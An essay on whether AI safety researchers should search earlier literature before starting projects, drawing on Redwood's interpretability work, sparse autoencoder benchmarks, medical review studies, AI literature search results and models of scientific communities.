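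Even so, program synthesis may be the comparison where reading prior work would have saved the most time. Before Casper's post, Greenblatt had tried to explain how very small language models decide whether the next word should be "is" or "was". He found many small rules, with corrections to the rules and corrections to those corrections, and no short way to write them down. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should basically not have done interpretability at all. Reading a textbook on program synthesis might have lowered the team's expectations, although it couldn't have shown them what those models had learned.

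Greenblatt recalls that the interpretability papers closest to Redwood's own work gave the team the impression that researchers understood networks better than they did, though he allows that he and his colleagues may have read them too carelessly. Searching only that literature would have turned up more papers that gave the same impression. Only papers from a field with different assumptions, or a test like causal scrubbing, were likely to correct it.

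### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

Sparse autoencoders took up far more of the field's effort than any of the overlaps on Casper's list. Many safety researchers worked on them in 2023 and 2024, hoping to make models easier to monitor and control. In early 2025, three groups compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks.

AxBench, a benchmark that researchers mostly at Stanford released in January 2025, tests whether a method can detect a concept in a model's activity and whether it can steer the model towards that concept. Asking the model in the prompt worked best for steering. One of the best detection methods was to subtract the average activity without the concept from the average activity with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either test.

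Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built on sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes on more than a hundred datasets. They chose conditions that might favor the autoencoder probes, such as very few examples or wrong labels. These probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, reported on tests of ways to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. An ordinary linear probe did almost perfectly, even on kinds of attack it hadn't trained on. Probes using sparse autoencoders did clearly worse on those unfamiliar attacks. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

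No search in 2023 could have found these results, because nobody had run the comparisons. The winning methods, which were linear probes, averages and prompts, were already in the older literature, and most people working on sparse autoencoders must have known about them. They still needed to test sparse autoencoders against these methods, which required only a list of obvious competitors and a task on which to compare them. A quick check can provide that list to someone who doesn't know the field, but researchers still have to run the comparison.

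In early 2023, Redwood tried to detect hidden triggers in models while they were running. The team began with complicated methods, some inspired by causal scrubbing, and eventually found that simple baselines did better. Greenblatt says they were too slow to discover this. They had looked at the literature but found it surprisingly messy, which he says made the work harder. Shlegeris says that around this time the team became more convinced that it should always start with the simplest method and compare everything else with it.

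Urgency could have contributed to the enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, since researchers in a hurry may take up whatever looks promising. But they also have the strongest reason to run a comparison that takes a few days before spending a year on refinements. Fashion, which Nanda blames for newcomers arriving late to such topics, explains the delay in running that comparison at least as well as urgency does.

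### Nobody has measured the rate

These cases show that safety researchers have missed or neglected relevant earlier work, and that at least one project lost several weeks as a result. They can't show how often this happens, because Casper looked for overlaps and wrote about those he found without counting the projects that had none. His count of survey subsections measures how much of a subject the community covered, and low coverage doesn't imply that the community repeated earlier work.

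Published cases are also a poor sample, and the direction of the bias is unclear. A team that learns halfway through a project that somebody else already has the result may drop it without telling anyone, which hides duplication. Successful searches also leave little trace, because a researcher who finds the answer in an afternoon never starts the project. On the other hand, people write about Redwood because it was large, well funded and disappointing.

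There seems to be no published estimate of how often AI safety projects duplicate earlier work. Producing one would take some effort but no new methods. Someone could draw 100 finished projects at random, including unpublished ones if their authors agreed, and have specialists look for relevant work that was available when each project began. The authors could then say whether they had known about it and how much time it would have saved.

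A sample of that size would be enough to decide whether a quick check is worthwhile. The one-day check before an eight-week project broke even at a chance of about 8 percent. If the specialists found work that would have halved the project in 20 of the 100 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 13 to 29 percent, which is above the break-even point. If they found such work in only two cases, the interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 7 percent, and people who go straight to the experiment would have good evidence for doing so.

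## How much a short search finds

Useful prior work saves time only if a search finds it. The calculations above use a guess of 0.6 for the recall of a one-day check. The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers have shortened thorough searches and counted what the shorter versions missed.

### What medicine loses by searching less

In a systematic review, medicine's version of a thorough review, researchers try to find every study that answers a question and then combine the results. *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews* (Borah, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 195 published reviews, which took an average of 67 weeks from the start of the project to publication, with a range of 6 to 186 weeks. Some of that time was spent waiting for journals, and many authors probably had other duties. The paper also cites an earlier study of 37 reviews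 by full-time specialists, which took a median of 1,110 hours of work, or about 28 weeks at 40 hours a week.

Reviewers also underestimate how long a review takes. *How long does it take to complete and publish a systematic review* found that reviewers of animal studies planned for a median of 6.8 months and needed 11.5 before they could submit to a journal. Automation can shorten the work a great deal. Clark, Glasziou and colleagues (2020) used software tools to finish a full review in two weeks.

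Writing and running the search takes up little of the time a review takes. In *It takes longer than you think*, a survey of medical librarians, the librarian's share of a review took a median of 18.5 hours. Most of the work comes afterwards, when the team sifts the results, reads the studies and extracts the data. Only about 3 percent of the records in Borah and colleagues' sample ended up in the reviews.

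Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018), in *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, repeated the search for each of 60 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for its thoroughness, in 14 shortened forms. The shortest used one medical database, and the longest used three databases plus the reference lists of the studies found. When a short search missed studies, the team recalculated the results and asked the original authors whether they would still draw the same conclusion. The conclusions changed in 27 percent of reviews with the worst method, which searched only the Embase database, and in 8 percent with the longest. These figures include cases in which the authors would only have become less certain. Searches that combined a database with another database or with reference lists led to the opposite conclusion in about 2 percent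 of reviews.

For the same project, Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2020), in *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches*, used 658 short searches to recalculate the main result of 47 of these reviews. Depending on the method, the estimated effect of the treatment was identical in 34 to 79 percent of them. In 6 to 13 percent, the estimate reversed direction or the team could no longer calculate it, though none of the reversed estimates was statistically significant. The losses were small partly because the trials that short searches missed were often small.

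The largest error had a different cause. In one review, two of the five trials were unpublished, and they carried 82.5 percent of the weight. Their data came from the company that sponsored them, and none of the short searches could find them. Safety researchers have the same problem with results that AI companies don't publish.

Searching only recent work is much riskier than searching a single database. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019) simulated both shortcuts on 2,512 Cochrane reviews. Searching only PubMed, a free medical search engine, would have changed the result by more than 20 percent or left no result in about one review in ten. Ignoring everything more than five years old would have found only a quarter of the studies and left about half of the reviews with no data. A safety researcher who reads only papers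 published since ChatGPT appeared is also limiting the search by date. This probably does less harm in AI, where findings go out of date faster, but it would hide older methods just as much.

### A few hours instead of a year

Most of these shortened searches still take more work than a quick check, because they reuse search terms that specialists had refined for the original review. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* (Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) tested a search closer to an afternoon's work. A specialist ran a simple PubMed query and looked up articles similar to two or three studies that the review's authors already knew. One person then screened the results and checked reference lists. Three people did this separately for each of three topics.

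| Topic | Median time for screening and reference lists | Studies the database search found | Studies left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug for Hodgkin's lymphoma | 2.1 hours | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| When to start hormone treatment for prostate cancer | 6.5 hours | 9 of 10 | 4 to 6 of 10 |
| Cash payments to reduce poverty | 22.6 hours | 7 of 21 | 8 to 10 of 21 |

The known studies count as found, which makes the search look more effective than it was, especially for lymphoma, where they were two of the three. On the prostate question, the search missed one study, but screeners rejected three to five relevant ones that it had found. Even so, the original authors would have drawn the same conclusion in seven of the nine attempts, sometimes with less certainty. In the other two, both about cash payments, they could not have drawn any conclusion.

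### Why safety researchers may find less

The database searches missed 15 studies across the three topics. All were either in journals that PubMed doesn't cover or in grey literature, meaning reports and other documents published outside journals. Much AI safety work is also grey literature, including forum posts and company web pages. Affengruber and colleagues think a short extra search for grey literature would have found more of the missing studies, and a safety researcher can also search the forums.

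Differences in vocabulary are harder to deal with. A drug has a standard name, and indexers label medical papers with terms from a fixed list. A safety researcher with an idea about how networks store concepts may not know an older field's name for it, such as "entanglement" for what is now called "superposition". Searching for the new name mostly finds papers that also use it, so the idea can look recent.

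A medical reviewer needs nearly every trial, but a safety researcher who wants to know whether a probe has already failed at detecting lies may need only one good paper. If a search finds each of k relevant papers with probability r, independently of the others, it finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − r)^k. If there are three relevant papers and r is one third, as in the database search on cash payments, the chance is about 70 percent.

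But the chances of finding each paper are not independent if the papers share a vocabulary. If all three use a term the researcher doesn't know, the search will probably miss all three, and the chance of finding any of them stays near one third or falls below it. However, a single paper that uses the older term can lead to the others through its references.

### Ten solved problems on a list of open ones

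A language model can get around part of the vocabulary problem, because a researcher can describe an idea without guessing its name. The best-known demonstration comes from mathematics. Thomas Bloom keeps an online list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the autumn of 2025, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke asked GPT-5 to look for a published solution to every problem marked open on the list. As they report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), it found solutions to ten and noteworthy partial results on ten others.

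Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced in October that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation because GPT-5 had found papers that he did not know about, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Weil's post has since disappeared. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, treated the affair as an embarrassing blunder. The announcement was one, but for anyone looking for prior work, the more interesting result is that GPT-5 found those papers.

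Some of these solutions were very hard to find by ordinary means. Erdős and a co-author had posed one problem in a 100-page paper with roughly 700 citations, any of which might have contained the answer. GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version of the model, found the solution on the first attempt from a screenshot of the problem's web page. A second solution was a side comment between two theorems, and the main work behind it was in an earlier paper in German.

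In a third case, a model connected a problem to a paper that uses different vocabulary. The problem asks about integrals of a certain kind of function. The 1984 paper that settles it mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, but proves a more general result about subharmonic functions. A keyword search would have had little to match, but GPT-5 identified the problem as a special case of that result.

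The search still missed many existing solutions. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind published a search of 700 problems still marked open. It found old solutions to nine more, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), or eight, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). If all of these were on the list at the time of the earlier search, Sawhney and Sellke had found at most 10 of 18 or 19 existing solutions, a little over half. The true share could be lower, because nobody knows how many solutions both searches missed.

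People using AI also repeated old work by accident. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted what he believed was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Barreto said this had now happened to him twice and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that another problem AI solved in January was a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the community's register contains about two dozen results that AI produced with little human help and for which someone only later found comparable earlier work.

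A model doesn't always mention earlier work that it could name if asked. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 a question they had been curious about for years, and it produced an elegant proof of half the answer. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof nearly three years earlier. When they asked GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. A researcher should therefore ask about earlier work separately, even if a model has been helping with the project and hasn't mentioned any.

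### Old ideas in new words

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, studied a harder case, in which the description of an idea hides where it came from. They asked 13 experts to look for borrowed ideas in 50 research proposals and papers written by AI systems. In 12 (24 percent), the experts found that the method matched an existing paper or took a large part from a few papers without credit, and the earlier papers' authors agreed. Including the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach those authors raises the figure to 36 percent.

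One proposal for measuring a language model's uncertainty matched a published method step by step. Its "resonance graph" was the published method's weighted adjacency matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. Experts in a previous study had read the same proposal without noticing the match, probably because they were asked to rate its novelty, not to look for a source.

Gupta and Pruthi then tested whether software could find the sources. They had GPT-4o disguise the ideas in 480 papers as new proposals, then asked two models to trace them using an academic search engine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet traced 51 percent and GPT-4o 69 percent. When the models were given the original paper alongside the proposal, so they only had to recognise the match, both caught about 89 percent. On a smaller set of 36 proposals, the academic search system OpenScholar and the plagiarism checker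 Turnitin caught none.

A search tool has much the same task when a safety researcher has unknowingly reinvented something, because it must find an old idea described in new words. The experiment may exaggerate the difficulty, because GPT-4o's wording was meant to avoid detection. The experts were also told to assume plagiarism, and the original authors sharply lowered four of the experts' scores, though the 24 percent figure already reflects those reductions. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones are better at searching.

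### AI search in 2026

*ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the relevant literature current tools find. It used a language model to write 1,111 requests for computer science papers, such as papers that test a given method on a given dataset, and compiled a list of the correct papers for each. Google Scholar's first 100 results contained 8 percent of the correct papers on average. PaperScout, the best complete search system tested, found 31 percent.

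A stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better. Using search tools that the team supplied, it found 65 percent of the correct papers for 100 of the requests, which PhD researchers had checked and refined. That figure counts everything the model returned, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may find more.

Recall depended heavily on the request. GPT-5.6 Sol found 82 percent of the papers when the request named a dataset or an experimental setting, but only 41 percent when it set limits on what to include. Search systems often look for words that the user wants to exclude. They also struggle with comparisons. When asked for papers showing that autonomous robots outperform human operators, the three specialised systems found related work but none of the nine correct papers. This is a serious weakness for safety researchers,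 who will often want to know whether anyone has shown that a new method beats a baseline.

GPT-5.6 Sol's way of searching is easy to copy. Its queries averaged three words, and it tried many different wordings, which brought up about 1,100 candidate papers per request. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used longer queries, brought up about 420 candidates and found 42 percent of the correct papers.

These figures cover only papers on arXiv, so they don't measure how well a model searches LessWrong or company websites. AI models compiled most of the lists of correct answers from titles and abstracts. Experts who checked a sample of the papers on those lists agreed that 86 percent belonged there.

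Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, checked how many of the references in 250 computer science papers a search could recover. Keyword queries recovered fewer than 20 percent. A system that also followed the references of the papers it found recovered more than 80 percent, but only by returning 10,000 candidates. With the best ranking method, the first 100 results included 22 percent of the references and the first 1,000 included 52 percent.

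Affengruber and colleagues assume that an expert can screen 100 abstracts an hour. At that speed, a person would see 22 percent of the references after an hour, 52 percent after ten hours and 80 percent after about a hundred. These figures are optimistic for someone starting a project, because the system worked from the full text of the finished paper.

However, a missing reference isn't always a loss. A language model rated only 51 percent of the papers cited by humans as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88 percent of the papers that the two best AI methods ranked highest. Some of the human citations reasonably credit software or classic methods, but human authors were also about 2.5 times as likely as the best AI methods to cite themselves or a direct collaborator. An AI search could therefore be most useful for finding people a researcher would never have thought to ask.

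### When searching costs almost nothing

Nanda sees less excuse for accidental repetition now, partly because a researcher can start an AI search in a minute. Suppose the search takes ten minutes of the researcher's attention and has a recall of only 0.3. If there is again a one in five chance that useful work exists, and finding it would halve the time the project takes, the search on average saves more time than it takes for any project longer than about five and a half hours.

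But ten minutes covers only the request. If the researcher spends another hour deciding which results matter, the search is worth doing only if the project would last at least about five days. AI tools also speed up the experiments, which reduces the time a search can save. If they cut a 40-day project to four days, the 70-minute search would no longer be worth doing. Skipping the search still makes sense for many small experiments because of the time it takes to read the results.

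A search that finds nothing also takes little time, but researchers can easily read too much into the result. Bloom and others now post failed AI searches on the Erdős site, and Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that a solution probably isn't in print. The strength of this evidence depends on the search's recall. If the chance that useful work exists is 20 percent before the search, an empty result lowers it to about 15 percent when recall is 0.3 and to about 8 percent when recall is 0.65. Before a project of several months, it would be worth searching again with different terms or asking someone from the older field.

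Judging relevance takes time because a paper can match a question closely and still not answer it. The 1984 paper settles Erdős's problem only if its definition of a subharmonic function allows a certain kind of singularity, and Sawhney and Sellke had to read it carefully to confirm that it does. The screeners on the prostate question saw all nine relevant studies and rejected up to five of them.

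A researcher also has to understand the project well enough to ask for the right thing. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wanted to know whether a certain set of functions had a property he needed. In 22 seconds, GPT-5 gave him a proof based on a known lemma he had never heard of, which he estimates saved him one to three hours. One of his research students then pointed out that the condition he had asked about was too strong. The proof did not cover the weaker condition he needed, so he had to go back to GPT-5.

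## Whether uninformed and duplicated work is wasted

Even a careful search misses papers, so some researchers will repeat earlier work. This matters less if the repeated work has some value. Some people argue that reading prior work early narrows a researcher's thinking, or that a field learns more when groups don't know each other's results. Others value a rediscovery as replication or training.

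### Copying the flaws in an example

Akash and Larsen worry that other people's ideas are hard to set aside, and experiments in engineering design give this some support. In 1991, Jansson and Smith asked designers, each working alone, for ideas for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Designers who also saw a picture of an existing solution tended to repeat its main features, including some that contradicted the brief, even when told to avoid particular features. Researchers call this design fixation. According to *Idea fixation in design*, the participants were senior mechanical engineering students and, in one experiment, professional engineers.

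*Fixation effects* reports that later attempts to replicate the effect mostly failed, and that some apparent fixation was closely related to designers' familiarity with existing products. A further experiment that controlled for familiarity found clear fixation when the designers came from the same discipline as those in Jansson and Smith's study and saw the same picture. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reviews work by Purcell and colleagues, who found fixation only when the example used principles from the designer's own expertise.

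The experiments showed people a picture of one finished product, whereas a literature search usually returns several competing methods with their results, and sometimes a report that one of them failed. The experiments are therefore most relevant to someone who reads a single paper and then designs a study. They also suggest that skipping the search gives little protection against being constrained by earlier work, because researchers already know the popular methods in their field, and familiar methods seem to be the ones that constrain people. Papers from a distant field might constrain them less, though that is a long way to extrapolate from experiments with coffee cups.

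Warning people about fixation may reduce it. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, Maier, Onarheim and Friis-Olivarius gave three of Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams that had learned about fixation copied fewer elements of the example than the control group (p = 0.025). The sample was small, but a researcher could take a similar precaution by writing down their own ideas for half an hour before searching.

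### Knowing the literature without obeying it

Reading can also discourage a researcher from trying something that would have worked. Steinhardt, who did many of his most successful projects against advice, thinks a major purpose of research is to find ideas that others expect to fail and show that they work. But he doesn't say how many of his projects failed after people advised him against them, so it is hard to know how much weight such advice deserves.

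Nor did he conclude that Redwood should have read less. He would have kept the team's problem and given up its unpromising approaches sooner.

A researcher can do the same with a discouraging paper. Suppose a search turns up a post reporting that probes for lying failed because they had learned the topic of each statement instead of its truth. The researcher can build a dataset in which every topic has as many true statements as false ones, and check on the first day whether the probe still fails, rather than simply dropping the project. If the post attributes the failure to the model's small size, trying a larger one may be enough. An expert's bare opinion that the idea won't work is less useful, because it gives the researcher nothing to test.

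### When less communication makes a group more reliable

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Kevin Zollman, 2007) makes the best-known argument that ignorance can help a whole field. In its hypothetical example, four medical researchers compare a new treatment with a familiar one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent, and each works on the treatment they expect to be better, so only two of them test the new one.

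Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it. Each result is 1.5 times as likely if the treatment is worse than if it is better. If everyone hears both results, even the most optimistic researcher will put the chance that the new treatment is better at only 46 percent, so nobody will test it again. More work on the old treatment cannot reveal the mistake. If the optimist had known only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56 percent, and she would have run another test. With these numbers, the chance of two misleading results is 16 percent.

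Zollman then simulated groups of three to ten researchers. Some groups were arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, while in others everyone saw all the results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often but took longer, because both good and bad results spread slowly. He also tested every possible network of six researchers. All succeeded 80 to 90 percent of the time, but the slowest took several times as long as the fastest.

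The ring has an advantage only when the question is very hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) varied these numbers. With six researchers and a new treatment that worked 51 percent of the time, the ring succeeded only about two percentage points more often. At 53 percent or more, the difference effectively disappeared.

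Larger groups also gained less from the ring. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original treatments, the ring always found the better treatment, while the fully connected group found it 99.12 percent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. If a round took a week, the connected group would finish in under five months and the ring in about 38 years.

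These numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts for a real field, but a researcher who expects transformative AI within a few years would have little reason to choose the ring. Zollman says that more connected groups are preferable when speed is very important. His argument also doesn't support working in complete isolation, because everyone in a ring still learns from neighbours and results eventually reach the whole group. He recommends limiting information only as long as no part of the network is cut off from the rest.

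A group can also protect an unpopular idea without hiding results. Rosenstock and colleagues discuss a related model in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. The ring outperformed the fully connected group when researchers did this 5 percent of the time, but the fully connected group did better at 35 percent. A safety team could likewise share every result and still ask one person to keep testing a method the others have given up on.

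### Ignoring, following or avoiding earlier work

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) compared three ways of responding to other people's research. They represented a topic as a grid of 10,201 possible approaches. The height of each square represented how significant the findings there would be, and the grid had two hills. "Controls" climbed towards higher ground and ignored everybody else. "Followers" preferred nearby approaches that others had tried successfully, and "mavericks" preferred nearby approaches that nobody had tried.

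The mavericks did far better than the controls and followers. However, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson found mistakes in the code (*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, 2015). On flat ground, the controls stood still 98 percent of the time. A follower with nobody nearby moved back and forth between two squares indefinitely, because the code used "greater than or equal to" where it needed "greater than". The table shows how groups of ten did before and after the corrections.

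| Group of ten | Found both peaks, original | Average steps, original | Found both peaks, corrected | Average steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls (ignore earlier work) | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks (avoid earlier work) | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The mavericks also did worse in the new runs, although Alexander and colleagues reported errors only in the other two rules. In groups of 100, the controls had explored 67 percent of the significant approaches after 200 steps and the mavericks 37 percent. Weisberg and Muldoon had also reported that adding a few mavericks made followers more productive, but this benefit disappeared with the corrected code.

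The corrected result doesn't establish that researchers should ignore prior work, even though the controls did so. Weisberg and Muldoon's model leaves out the resources research uses, and it treats reading a paper and running an experiment as the same kind of visit, each taking one step. It therefore cannot show whether an afternoon of reading is worth two months of laboratory work. The mavericks don't support skipping the search either, since they have to know what others have tried in order to avoid it.

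The benefit of learning from others also depends on the problem. Alexander and colleagues built a second model in which each researcher holds a set of beliefs, and the value of one belief can depend on several others. When these dependencies were random, copying other people's improvements didn't affect how well the group did. When similar sets of beliefs had similar value, copying helped a lot. In one version, researchers who copied took 215 steps on average, and those who worked alone took 989. In practice, nobody knows in advance which kind of problem they have.

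Johanna Thoma (2015), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, raised a different objection to the followers. She saw no reason for a scientist to repeat an approach, since doing so adds nothing in Weisberg and Muldoon's model. She replaced the followers with "extractors", who work close to successful research without repeating it, and the mavericks with "explorers", who move away from what others have done.

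Thoma's groups benefited from knowing about each other's work. When researchers could see and move only one square, groups of only explorers made the fastest early progress. When they could see and move at least three squares, mixed groups did best, and progress sped up as the range grew to ten squares. It slowed again when researchers could see and move across the whole field, apparently because the extractors neglected the lower hill once someone had found the higher one. The same setting controlled how much researchers knew and how easily they could change direction, so the two effects can't be separated. But the results don't support the idea that knowing only one's immediate surroundings is best.

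The danger in Thoma's widest-ranging groups was that too many people pursued the best-known result. One possible remedy comes from a later model by Jingyi Wu, in which groups did better when members adopted a solution that was merely better than their own, instead of always taking the best one they knew about. This kept approaches varied for longer, provided members did not copy one another too often.

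### One idea under two names

A commenter on Casper's post about interpretability thought it was not necessarily bad for two groups to work on the same idea under different names. The commenter argued that literatures are messy, that nobody can engage with everything, and that researchers who share a topic rarely do exactly the same technical work. The commenter also thought that renaming ideas or starting from scratch can help a field progress.

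Casper answered that it wasn't necessarily good either. He said the different terms had confused and limited him, and he thought the older literature on entanglement had produced several useful methods while the safety community had not. He asked what anyone had gained from the separation in this case. Besides the missing citations, he objected to the confusion and redundant work he thought the newer line of research was causing.

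In reply, the commenter distinguished a normal field, in which groups have their own vocabulary, from an isolated group that wastes effort because it doesn't communicate. Casper's evidence seemed consistent with either. To make his case, he would need to show that someone had claimed a result as new when a particular paper already contained it, or that the separation had caused avoidable confusion.

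This is a reasonable standard, and Casper's own confusion only partly meets it. But Casper had asked for a benefit of having two vocabularies for entanglement and superposition, and the commenter didn't name one. In Zollman's model, groups that hear less from each other are slower to abandon the same idea, which is a possible benefit. But it depends on the groups eventually exchanging results, and different names make this harder because neither group's searches find the other's papers. If the groups take several years to discover each other, the exchange may come too late for a researcher with short timelines.

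### Rediscovery as replication

Weisberg and Muldoon say that discovering the structure of DNA twice isn't very useful, except that repeating the crucial experiments helps establish that the first answer was right. Repeating work is also useful for finding errors. Alexander and colleagues point out that if earlier researchers misjudged an approach, people who avoid anything already explored could miss its value for a very long time.

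A repeated study adds less if it could go wrong for the same reasons as the original. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* describes a model in which two pieces of evidence are more independent when the background theories behind their methods overlap less. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a probe can detect lies, and a test of the probe succeeds 80 percent of the time if it can and 20 percent of the time if it can't. One success raises the probability to 80 percent, and a second, fully independent success raises it to 94 percent. If the second team used the same flawed dataset, so that its test was bound to agree with the first, the probability stays at 80 percent.

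A researcher who unknowingly repeats a study has the advantage of feeling no pressure to match its published number. But not knowing about a study doesn't make someone's methods independent of it. Two people in the same community may use the same popular dataset, or ask the same AI model to write their evaluation code, and so make the same mistake. Researchers in separate fields are more likely to have different assumptions, which makes their agreement more informative. They are also more likely to use different terms, though, so nobody may notice that they agree.

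An accidental repeat is also harder to interpret than a deliberate replication when its results differ from the original's. The second researcher will probably have changed the model, the data and the measure of success, so any of them could explain the disagreement. Someone who knows about the first study can change one thing at a time and choose a sample large enough to detect an effect of the reported size. They can also choose which result to check, and replicating a finding that ten other projects rely on is much more useful than replicating an arbitrary one.

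### Rediscovery as training

Repeating known work can be good practice, an assumption behind Nanda's advice on throwaway projects. But a newcomer gets the same practice from repeating a result on purpose, and can use the published answer to find mistakes in their code. If part of the exercise is to work out the method alone, a mentor can choose a solved problem and hold back the paper until the newcomer has finished.

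An experienced researcher who spends two months accidentally repeating an existing paper's work gets much less training from it. They may learn more about the subject than they would have from reading the paper, but they could have reproduced its main result in a few days and spent the rest of the time on the next question.

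## Publishing early as a substitute for searching

A researcher who posts their first rough numbers where specialists will see them might hear about an earlier paper in the first week, instead of taking two months to repeat its result. Specialists can recognise an old idea under a new name, which a keyword search often can't, and may know of unpublished work. The researcher doesn't have to search the literature, because people who would have read the post anyway do it for them.

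Publishing early looks worthwhile on the invented numbers used above for a 40-day project. Suppose the researcher works for three days and then writes a rough post in half a day. If useful prior work exists in one case out of five and would halve the remaining work, the post saves time on average as long as readers point out such prior work more than about one time in seven. A comment that arrives after the project is over saves the author no time, so the method suits only people willing to show unfinished work.

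Publishing sooner also helps other researchers. Vale (2015) argued in *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* that when laboratories wait to collect more data before publishing, they keep crucial results from other scientists for longer. In safety research, Google DeepMind's interpretability team has posted a series of short write-ups that it didn't consider good enough for a full paper. In one, *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda report that a single feature from a sparse autoencoder made a model sound angry more effectively than an existing method did, but that their results for steering toward weddings were mixed. A team that published only polished papers might not have reported the mixed results.

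### What readers have contributed

Publishing early works best as a substitute for searching when the people who know a subject all read the same site. On the Erdős problems site, another user spotted Barreto's accidental repetition of earlier work within a few hours.

One example from safety research is the early work on sparse autoencoders. Three researchers at the company Conjecture posted an interim report on using them to separate concepts that share neurons. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reports that the method worked on simulated data but struggled on real models. For that replication, outsiders repeated the simulated part and released their code, because the original code was proprietary. Two more replications followed, one at Anthropic. In the comments, someone from Anthropic said that a team there had been working on very similar things. Other readers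 criticised the simulated data, and one of the original researchers became less confident in it.

No search could have found Anthropic's unpublished work or produced those replications. A later, formal paper that built on the report connects more clearly to the older literature, describing the task as equivalent to sparse dictionary learning, which has been studied since at least 1997. The early attention also did not quickly lead to a test against simple methods. The comparisons that disappointed the field came only in early 2025.

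### Who does the searching

In 2023, a forum post introduced a way to steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations. A reader complained about the post's discussion of earlier work, saying he had needed many minutes to find one sentence, in a footnote, about a paper on "task vectors", which change a model's behaviour by editing its weights. He also suggested a 2016 paper on arithmetic with word representations.

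The complaint was partly a misunderstanding, because confusing formatting had led the reader to think the post cited two papers when it cited 14. The researcher who wrote that part had searched before posting and had found two papers that steered language models in a similar way. He could say that his team's method was new in finding its vectors without an optimisation process, whereas task vectors require extra training. After the exchange he moved the footnotes into the main text and added headings.

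The post got better partly because the reader spent his own time on it. If an author skips an hour's search and 200 readers each spend five minutes wondering whether the result is new, the readers lose almost 17 hours in total. One knowledgeable comment near the top of the page could prevent most of that if it arrived soon enough. The author saves the hour either way and has little personal reason to care about their time.

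Authors also can't conclude much if no reader points out prior work. The specialist may never have opened the post, and readers with the same training as the author probably have the same gaps in their knowledge. The reader who complained in 2023 had seen a good number of papers on this kind of steering in the previous year, but thought many forum readers would be new to the idea and would overestimate its novelty.

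### Work that later searches miss

An early post becomes prior work that the next researcher has to be able to find. References help a great deal, since Sahu and colleagues recovered most of a paper's relevant literature only when they followed citations. If a post cites nothing, nobody can find it by checking what cites the older papers it resembles, and readers who find it another way won't learn about those papers from it.

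Where work is published also affects whether people find it. In August 2022, a researcher urged forum authors to also post their best work on arXiv so that it would appear in Google Scholar. One commenter who had prepared evidence summaries for government and industry said they had almost always excluded anything that such indexes didn't cover.

People disagree about how much work it takes to put research on arXiv. A mathematician with 28 papers there said that submitting one usually took less than 15 minutes. Another commenter logged 89 hours turning a blog post into a paper, though much of that went on new writing, figures and citations. arXiv rejected Nanda's forum post on how a small network learns modular arithmetic, first when he submitted it as a plain PDF and again after he paid someone to typeset it.

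Unpublished work is worse still, because no search will find it. The anonymous critics of Redwood's injury project complained in 2023 that the organisation had never written up a significant fraction of its research. They estimated that writing up takes perhaps 10 to 20 percent of a project's time, and that putting the result online takes less, since a team needs a write-up for its own new members anyway. They also thought the unpublished work was mostly weaker than what Redwood had published, and that some of its leaders worried about the harm a poor paper could do.

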